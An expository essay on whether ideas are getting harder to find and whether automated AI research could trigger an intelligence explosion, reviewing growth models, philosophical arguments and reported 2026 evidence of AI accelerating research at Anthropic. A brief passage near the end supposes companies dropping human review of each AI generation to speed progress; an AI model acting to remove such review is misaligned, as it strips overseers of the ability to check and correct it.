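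Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, use agricultural data to question whether growth slowed because researchers became less productive. One problem is that research can take decades to affect what farmers grow, so dividing this year's growth by this year's number of researchers makes research look unproductive whenever that number is rising quickly. This delay could exaggerate the decline in research productivity, but it would hardly explain, on its own, a decline that continued for 85 years.

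### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) also looked for a slowdown, using citations in about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that a truly new discovery makes people stop citing the work that came before it.

Their index gives a paper +1 for each later paper that cites it but none of its references, −1 for each that cites both, and 0 for each that cites only the references. The paper's score is the average of these values. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both, and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field. The number of highly disruptive papers hardly changed, though, because scientists were publishing many more papers. A constant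 number of breakthroughs from a growing number of researchers would fit well with what Bloom and his coauthors found.

The measured fall in disruptiveness may come largely from errors in the data. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science*, point out that a paper with no recorded references automatically gets the highest possible score, 1, because the database cannot show later papers citing its references. Such entries are more common among older papers, although most of these papers did list references. Suppose 10 percent of papers are missing their references in an early year and 1 percent in a later one, while every other paper scores zero. Even if science had not changed, the average score would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, a 90 percent decline.

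Other critics note that papers now have longer reference lists. This makes later authors more likely to cite at least one of a paper's references, which lowers that paper's score. Park and his coauthors have replied that a decline remains after they correct for missing references. Until researchers agree on the size of the decline, citation data are much weaker evidence of a slowdown than data on crop yields or chips.

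### The case that progress need not slow

Mokyr thinks progress can stay fast because technology keeps giving scientists better tools. The telescope, microscope and barometer made much of the 17th-century scientific revolution possible. X-ray crystallography revealed the structure of DNA and contributed to 29 other Nobel Prize–winning projects. Scientists now have lasers and fast computers, and the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $95 million in 2001 to about $1,250 in 2015. In the ideas equation, better tools raise δ, which could make up for ideas getting harder to find.

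But scientists were already using computers and lasers during much of the period that Bloom and his coauthors studied, and research productivity fell anyway, though probably less steeply than it would have without better tools. Mokyr can reply that the most important technologies take decades to have their full effect. He notes that someone who looked at steam power in Britain in 1775 would have thought its impact minimal.

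He also argues that official figures miss much of today's progress. Statisticians designed gross domestic product for what he calls "a wheat-and-steel economy", and they struggle to measure better medical care, free online services, or a phone that replaces a camera and a map. But statisticians have always missed some improvements, so this explains a slowdown only if they now miss more than before.

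Mokyr thinks official figures miss more growth than they used to, partly because hard-to-measure industries have expanded. Health care, for example, rose from 13.1 to 17.1 percent of the American economy between 1995 and 2014. Even if official figures understate improvement in health care by as much as 5 percentage points a year, its larger share adds only 0.2 points to the error for the whole economy. Gordon's figures show a slowdown of about 0.6 points, so health care could explain at most a third of it, and other industries would have to account for the rest.

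Corn yields offer a way around this problem. In *Is Technological Progress Slowing?*, Clancy points out that corn is much the same product as it was 150 years ago, whereas a car today is very different from one made 50 years ago. Yet percentage growth in corn yields has also slowed sharply, which hidden improvements in quality can hardly explain.

Mokyr makes a less familiar argument that past growth looks better than it was. Factories and power plants polluted the air without paying for it, and people now have to deal with the damage. If a wind farm that produces electricity for 15.5 cents per kilowatt-hour replaces a coal plant that produced it for 15 cents, measured productivity falls by about 3 percent, even if the switch is well worth it for the climate. Some of the apparent slowdown may therefore come from people starting to pay environmental costs that earlier generations ignored,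 though Mokyr does not know how much.

These arguments all suggest that progress could continue at about its present pace or somewhat faster, but not that it will double every decade. Mokyr considers it unresolved whether the feedback from technology to science will eventually weaken.

Predictions of permanent stagnation also have a poor record. The economist Alvin Hansen proposed the idea of "secular stagnation" in 1939, at the end of the Great Depression, and the fastest worldwide growth in history followed soon after the Second World War. American productivity growth slowed in the 1970s and recovered in the mid-1990s, then slowed again in the 2000s and recovered after 2019. Neither recovery raised it much above its rate in the 1950s and 1960s.

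## Whether continued acceleration needs superintelligence

Growth sped up for thousands of years partly because better technology fed more people, who in turn came up with more ideas. That feedback weakened once families grew richer and had fewer children. For acceleration to resume, something else has to supply ever more research. Vinge thought the decisive change would be the creation of minds greater than ours. Several economists have since argued that machines only as good as human researchers would be enough if they were cheap and numerous.

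### Vinge's argument from computer hardware

In his 1993 essay, Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it might happen:

- Researchers build superhumanly intelligent computers.
- A large computer network and its users together become superhumanly intelligent.
- People work so closely with computers that the combination counts as superhuman.
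- Biologists find ways to improve the human mind.

The first three depend on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates on its steady improvement over the previous few decades. The dates also depend on how powerful the brain is, which nobody knew. At a workshop in 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. Another minority thought the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the smaller gap would take about 20 years to close and the larger one about 66.

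Vinge proposes a new cause of rapid change, so the record of the last 10,000 years, when change had other causes, neither supports his forecast nor counts against it. He opens his essay with the acceleration of technology in the 20th century, but his argument would be just as strong if progress had been steady since farming began and only computers had improved quickly.

Vinge uses history only as an analogy. Animals adapt at about the speed of natural selection, whereas people can imagine the results of an action before trying it. Vinge thinks this lets us solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution could, and he expects machines that run such mental simulations at much higher speeds to outpace us by as much. But people could presumably imagine results long before farming, when technology still changed very slowly.

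Vinge considered the third route, which he called intelligence amplification, probably much easier than building an intelligent machine from scratch. He thought someone with a Ph.D. and a good computer could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If so, people with computers had passed one measure of greater-than-human intelligence by 1993 and growth did not explode, so his argument depends on a much larger advantage.

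### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. At a million times human speed, a mind like ours would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds, but Vinge doubted that speed could substitute for a better kind of mind. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would "add up to any human insight".

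Some of the disagreement over whether acceleration needs superintelligence comes from this distinction. A million fast copies of a competent engineer could do far more research than all the engineers alive today, though no copy would have an idea that a human couldn't. Someone who judges intelligence by total output might call the copies a superintelligence, but someone who uses the word to mean strong superhumanity would not.

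Vinge expected that without superhuman minds there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He does not explain why people would fail to absorb them. In the future he describes without a singularity, hardware improvement levels off in the early 2000s because engineers cannot automate the design work that further improvement requires. People have very powerful computers and perhaps a golden age, but progress ends.

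In that scenario, progress ends because there are no automated designers. Machines as good as human engineers could do the design work, so Vinge's account gives no clear reason why improving hardware further would require superhuman minds.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Vinge took the mechanism of his runaway from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more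 likely than not that someone would build one in the 20th century.

Good's argument gives a reason to expect a series of successively better machines, but whether they would produce an explosion depends on how large each improvement is and how long it takes. His definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't settle either. If each machine were 10 percent better than the last and took ten years to build, 50 years of self-improvement would bring a gain of about 60 percent.

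Kurzweil argues in the opposite direction, from accelerating progress to superhuman intelligence. He writes that unenhanced humans clearly cannot think fast enough to keep up, so most thinking will eventually take place outside biological brains. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, so that a year for them would be like a millennium. They would use their abilities to become even more intelligent.

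This argument assumes that the acceleration will continue. If people cannot think fast enough to sustain it, it may stop instead, as the acceleration of population growth did. Kurzweil does not expect a mathematical singularity. He writes that growth rates will stay finite and only look infinite to people as they are now.

### How much research acceleration would need

The ideas equation from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how fast research would have to expand. Suppose technology grows by 1 percent a year at first and the growth rate doubles every decade. If λ is 1, so that no research effort is wasted, the amount of research has to rise by

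(increase in the growth rate) × (increase in the level of technology)^β

The second factor makes up for ideas getting harder to find. The table compares a β of 0.2, the value for computer chips, with a β of 3, the value for the whole American economy. Research starts at 1 in both cases.

| Years | Growth rate | Level of technology | Research needed if β = 0.2 | Research needed if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
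| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2% | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 4% | 1.5 | 4.4 | 15 |
| 30 | 8% | 2.7 | 9.8 | 166 |
| 40 | 16% | 8.7 | 25 | 10,600 |

Human researchers might be enough for the first decade or two. But if even one person in 10,000 is a researcher today, the last figure in the table would require more researchers than there are people in the world.

Machines could provide the required growth in research. If the number of AI researchers doubled every year, it would grow 10,600-fold in a little over 13 years, well within the 40 years in the table. They would not have to be cleverer than human researchers, because the equation depends only on how much research gets done. But with β at 3, yearly doubling can sustain technological growth of at most about 23 percent a year. That would be a growth explosion, but for the rate to keep rising, the growth rate of the number of AI researchers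 would have to keep rising too.

### Machines no better than people

Hanson expects cheap copies of human-level minds to be enough for a new growth mode. The simplest version of this idea does not require new inventions. If machines can do every job, including building more machines, and a set of them takes two years to copy itself, then output doubles every two years, or grows 41 percent a year, even if the machines never improve.

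Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion from a review of economic models. Fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research. Automating research would speed up the change, but might not be enough to cause it on its own. This supports Hanson's view that abundant labor matters more than exceptional minds. But full automation would require machines to do essentially all the work, including mining, construction and repairs.

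Copying machines makes growth fast but only exponential. For growth to keep accelerating, the machines also have to improve technology. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two kinds of feedback that could sustain the acceleration: progress in one field of research helps research in others, and a larger economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if together they outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, automating all software research and 5 percent of the research in other fields produced a mathematical singularity within six years.

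The six-year figure comes from the model's equations, like the earlier dates for infinite population and output. The more useful result is that the feedback can be strong enough with very little automation outside software. Ord points out that the AI in this model is only as good at research as a person, and improves by needing less computing power.

His simplified version shows how the mechanism works. Let C be the amount of computing power, and let A now stand for how efficiently software turns it into research. The number of AI researchers is then C × A. Putting this in place of L in the ideas equation gives

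g = δ·C^λ·A^(λ − β)

If C stays the same, growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. The equation is the same as the earlier one for a population limited by food, with θ equal to 1 and computers in place of land. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, so the feedback that ended with the demographic transition would start again.

Ord calls this a "labour explosion" because only the number of workers explodes, not their intelligence. He considers it a lower bound on what might happen, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. They almost certainly would. Acceleration could therefore resume without superintelligence and still produce it soon afterward, perhaps before the rest of the economy had changed much.

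### Chalmers's argument for a runaway

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, turned Good's idea into an explicit argument. The philosopher uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues in three steps:

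1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Each step assumes that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research, prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities.

For the first step, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who can plan should be able to produce it much faster. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

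The second step depends on whether people create AI by a method that is easy to extend. Chalmers notes that biological reproduction is not such a method, since having better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Copying a brain is also hard to extend, because a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. But programmers can usually improve a program, and a learning system can usually learn more.

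The third step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each 10 percent gain leads to another 10 percent gain in the next generation, intelligence grows 100-fold in 49 generations. Chalmers suggests that the gains could instead shrink. If a 10 percent gain leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the machines keep improving but never get more than about 21 percent better than the first.

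Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some kind of machine, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. He also thinks the argument can work without a single quantity called intelligence. Programming ability could take its place, because better programmers can write programs that are better at programming. An explosion in programming ability would then raise any other ability that depends on it, though Chalmers doubts that every ability we care about does. Scientific ability more plausibly depends on it than happiness does.

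Chalmers separates this intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which needs only human-level designers. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed the speed explosion in 1985. Suppose human-level AI takes two years to double the speed of computers. The same AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Speed goes to infinity after four years, although the designers never become more intelligent. This is the clearest example of a mathematical singularity without Vinge's strong superhumanity.

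### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt that they would then improve quickly enough for runaway growth.

Thorstad's first objection is that the claim is extraordinary and therefore needs extraordinary evidence. Machines would have to become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, and ordinary growth would take a long time to get there. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. It is fair to demand such evidence from anyone who predicts superintelligence within days or months. The objection has less force against a prediction of explosive economic growth, and Thorstad sets aside weaker economic claims as controversial but worth serious consideration.

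His second reason is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that the cause is the problems rather than the people working on them, so AI researchers would face it too. He is probably right, but the models above already include this growing difficulty, and growth in them still accelerates if the number of AI researchers rises fast enough to overcome it.

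The third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest does not change, the whole process is only ten times as fast. The remaining tenth might be building a chip factory. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones emphasize full automation because rapid progress on some tasks cannot sustain growth if other essential tasks lag behind.

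The limit is less severe if more of one task can make up for less of another. If people still do a tenth of the research tasks and nothing can make up for them, unlimited AI labor raises research output to ten times what people could do alone. With the limited substitution that Tadepalli considers most likely, output rises to about 370 times that level. Economists estimated that degree of substitution mostly from studies of machines and workers in the wider economy, so its relevance to AI research is uncertain.

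Thorstad's fourth reason is physical. Chips need more energy as engineers make them denser, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers agrees that physics sets a limit, but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near it. Thorstad's examples are a good reason to expect hardware to improve more slowly, but not to expect intelligence to stop near the human level.

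The fifth reason is that growth in computing power is a poor measure of growth in intelligence. Researchers have applied exponentially more computing power to chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, yet performance has improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in computing power.

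This is his weakest argument, because the straight line depends on measuring skill with chess and Go ratings, which are logarithmic. He also wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure with consistent exponential growth. The nonprofit METR has since offered one, the length of the tasks that AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. But Ord warns that it could go to infinity if AI merely became perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks METR uses.

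Thorstad's criticism of the evidence that earlier defenders gave is more convincing. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. This is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. The comparison also confuses intelligence with the ability to design computers, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design one.

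The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more detailed case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He models a machine's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty, which he calls recalcitrance. In one example, a machine's intelligence goes to infinity after 18 months, because the machine contributes more effort as it improves while the difficulty falls. Bostrom cites Moore's law as evidence that the difficulty falls, assuming that engineers kept doubling computer power with constant effort. But research effort rose 18-fold, which suggests that the difficulty increased.

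Thorstad shows that neither philosopher had good evidence for the growth rates a runaway would need. He doesn't claim to rule out such rates. Since 2024, several researchers have tried to measure them.

### Can software progress sustain itself?

Most newer studies consider software alone, because changing software is much faster than building chip factories. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less, and concludes from preliminary evidence that software improvements alone could cause one.

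Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort produces more than enough extra AI labor for the next doubling, so progress accelerates. Progress slows if r is below 1, because the extra labor is not enough. In Ord's simplified version of the equation, r is λ/β.

Tadepalli collects estimates of r for several kinds of software. The last column shows how much each doubling of cumulative research would change the growth rate if efficiency were the only constraint.

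| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range | Change in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | −11% |
| Current AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | +5% |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | +15% |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | +20% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | +85% |

Four of the five central estimates of r are above 1, but only one range excludes a slowdown. The estimates are too uncertain and too close to 1 to show whether r for AI research is above or below it. Ord adds that even an accurate estimate would describe only the recent past. Whether growth goes to infinity depends on how r changes as the software improves, and easy improvements may run out.

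Tadepalli also doubts that r is enough. In the usual models, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. He finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI gets out of a given computer, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

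AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little computing power for its own tasks, but the tasks people still do limit progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same computing power has to cover more tasks. This model therefore requires greater capability, but each newly automated task only requires AI to do what people already do.

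Tadepalli estimated efficiency mainly from how much less computing it takes each year to reach the same score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After combining this with three other measures, he put the improvement at about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the yearly efficiency improvement by the logarithm of the yearly staff growth gives 1.07.

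To measure capability, he used METR's task lengths. He estimated that each time AI becomes able to do tasks twice as long, it can take over about 60 percent of the work people still have to do. Only 46 percent of the growth in task length came from better software, and the rest from more computing power. The resulting capability ratio is 3.45, well above the 1 it needs to exceed. With no substitution between tasks, the same central figures would still give about 1.35.

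When Tadepalli allowed for the uncertainty in all his inputs, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. In 37 percent, efficiency alone fell short. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose, most of all those for efficiency. Progress never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it did in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

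Two assumptions probably make these results too favorable to an explosion. The 60 percent figure comes from the 96 tasks METR used to test AI, which may have little in common with researchers' usual work. The calculation also counts only staff as research effort. If researchers found some of the improvements because they had more computers for experiments, efficiency would improve more slowly once the number of computers stopped growing. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out this constraint.

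An explosion could rely on hardware as well as software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software feedback could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent. It gives 65 percent for better chip designs and manufacturing methods, and 80 percent for producing more chips. These are qualitative judgments, but their order makes sense because building more chips does not require new ideas, so the growing difficulty of finding them matters less. It does require factories, so this feedback would take longer to have an effect.

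### How fast the loop can turn

Even if each generation of AI produces a better one, the time each generation takes, which Ord calls the generation time, limits how far growth can accelerate. In Solomonoff's example, the first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months. Suppose that no later doubling can take less than three months, because engineers have to make and test the new chips. If doublings stay at three months, speed grows exponentially, rising 16-fold every year but never becoming infinite.

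Ord thinks feedback loops very likely have a minimum duration. Some take only seconds, as when AI rewrites the instructions around a model, but these change a small part of the system and probably run out of improvements quickly. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines might take decades. AI could shorten all of these loops, but probably not to zero.

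He therefore expects acceleration to be temporary. Progress would speed up as AI took over more of the research, settle into exponential growth at a much faster rate once the work was fully automated, and finally level off near some limit. Chips, energy or training data might set that limit. The need for experiments might also limit progress, because even a perfect reasoner could not deduce every fact. Many recent AI advances came from training on problems with answers that a computer can check, and progress might stall in fields without such answers, however much computing power was available.

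People could also become the slowest part of the process. If engineers had to spend a month reviewing each new generation of AI, there could be at most twelve generations a year, however quickly the machines worked. Companies could avoid that delay by dropping the review, but customers, courts and voters would still need time to decide how to use the machines' inventions. This second delay may be the best interpretation of Vinge's unabsorbed riches, and superhuman minds would not necessarily remove it. Even if they could design a new medicine in an afternoon, testing whether it prevents disease over ten years would still take a decade.

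## Whether AI is already speeding up research and the economy

Models of automated research show how machines could restart the acceleration. Researchers can now partly check whether this is happening, because AI companies use their own systems to help build the next ones.

This evidence directly concerns the proposed cause of the next acceleration, so it could show that this cause is weak or missing. Extending a curve of population or output means assuming that whatever drove past growth will continue, and von Foerster's forecast failed when parents began having fewer children. The AI record, however, covers only about two years, and most of the data belong to companies that sell AI.

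### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

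The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these results:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's test scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
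| Anthropic's test scores, other analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

All of these figures are above 1, but a pace of 1.1 would hardly count as an acceleration. METR suggests that the figure across all developers is lower because the earlier figures for Anthropic may be too low, which could exaggerate the change, or because Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

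The conclusion also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, with the release of Mythos in April 2026, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the company's unreleased models rule this out. This is the old dispute about world output on a much shorter timescale. Even a permanent doubling of the pace wouldn't show that it will double again.

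The index also has no natural unit, so a rise of ten points may mean more at one level than at another. The tests are running out of hard questions, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. It is uncertain how much of the gain carries over to messier work.

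METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times what it was, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

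Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment and disclosed which kinds of evidence were missing, which gives some reason to trust its judgment. Still, the public case rests mainly on one index, and METR's strongest evidence that AI is the cause remains private.

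### How much help would double the pace?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

AI improves through better software and more computing power for training. Suppose each normally supplies half of the progress. If the contribution from computing power stays the same, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. If software normally supplies two-thirds of the progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

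Better software in turn requires both researchers and experiments, and experiments need computers. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally, so software progress is proportional to

√(research labor × computing power for experiments)

With the same computers, tripling software progress takes nine times as much labor. Because the first step is uncertain, she gives a range of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. She therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as productive, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

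Anthropic's staff informally estimated the gain at about twelve times. This agreement is weak evidence, because people are bad at estimating such gains. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because it was small and partly because earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that the number of computers for experiments grew only at its usual rate. When researchers can test more ideas, their company has a strong reason to buy them more computers. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

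labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If labor and computing power both rise fourfold, software progress also rises fourfold, whereas the extra labor alone would raise it only about 2.1-fold. When Tadepalli accounts for such growth in computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this objection, since Tadepalli is concerned with the computing power that researchers use for experiments. A defender of the 80 percent figure could say that AI made the additional computers worth buying, so their effect should be attributed to AI. That may be a fair account of the past, but it is less helpful for forecasting. A company can copy AI researchers in minutes but has to wait for new chips to be manufactured, so the acceleration will be harder to sustain the more it depends on computers.

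Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of its analysis of bottlenecks. The forecast assumes that each gain in AI's ability speeds up research enough to produce a larger one. One year of faster progress fits that assumption, but it also fits a pace that soon levels off at twice the old one.

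The result surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. This is a reason to take the upper end of METR's range seriously, because the estimate did not simply confirm what people already believed.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind on their own progress

Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than METR's. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that no system could yet design its own successor without people. In its August 2026 risk report, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the risk report called a factor above two plausible, and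 that METR calculated from one of its indicators that progress had sped up 1.97 times.

The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and the change must plausibly come from AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concludes from METR's findings that the company had probably already crossed it.

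METR and Anthropic can both be right, because they use different baselines. METR compares the current pace with the average over about a year and a half, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. If that pace was, for example, 20 percent above METR's average, METR's estimate of 1.9 would be about 1.6 on Anthropic's measure.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

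A month later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities and credited it with a faster release schedule. But he did not claim that the process ran without people, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026).

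AI can contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up. Chip density, for example, kept growing at the same rate only because the industry hired 18 times as many researchers. Google DeepMind's AI may similarly be making up for the fact that new ideas are harder to find. A faster release schedule is also weak evidence that progress is speeding up. The company released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks, but these offered different balances of speed and depth, so each version was not necessarily more capable than the one before.

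Anthropic may also be ahead in using AI for research, or its index may be more sensitive to the things the company has improved. Because there is no common measure of progress at the two companies, the fairest reading is that AI now does a substantial part of AI research and has probably sped it up at one leading company.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provides evidence that outsiders can check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians considered it the most important unsolved problem in their field.

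Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The proof is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed the steps the next day with several proof-checking programs. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that this test is far stricter than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. People still had to check that the statement in the code was really the Riemann hypothesis. Two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it as a proof of the classical conjecture.

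The proof was a joint effort. In Alpöge's account, reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some people wonder whether this is the beginning of superintelligence. The division of labor is strong evidence against the view that AI can only rearrange what people already know, but it doesn't settle whether superintelligence has begun.

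A single famous result is poor evidence of acceleration if someone picks it afterward. The Riemann proof is better evidence than most, because the Clay Mathematics Institute put the problem on a list of seven in 2000, before anyone could have chosen it to support an argument about AI. Mathematicians solved one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, between 2000 and 2025. In 2026, AI helped to solve two more within about three months. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on the same day as the Riemann proof. Seven problems are too few to estimate a growth rate, but the change is hard to attribute to choosing the problems in hindsight.

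The implications for other fields are much less clear. Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, and a computer can check an AI system's proofs as often as necessary at little cost. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* notes that recent progress has been most striking in fields where answers are easy to verify. Mathematics therefore shows roughly how quickly research can move when reasoning is the main constraint. In medicine, even with a brilliant idea, researchers still have to wait to see whether patients get better or worse.

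AI research falls between the two, because testing a change takes minutes for a small program but sometimes months for a large model. The results in mathematics are better evidence for rapid progress in software than in chip factories.

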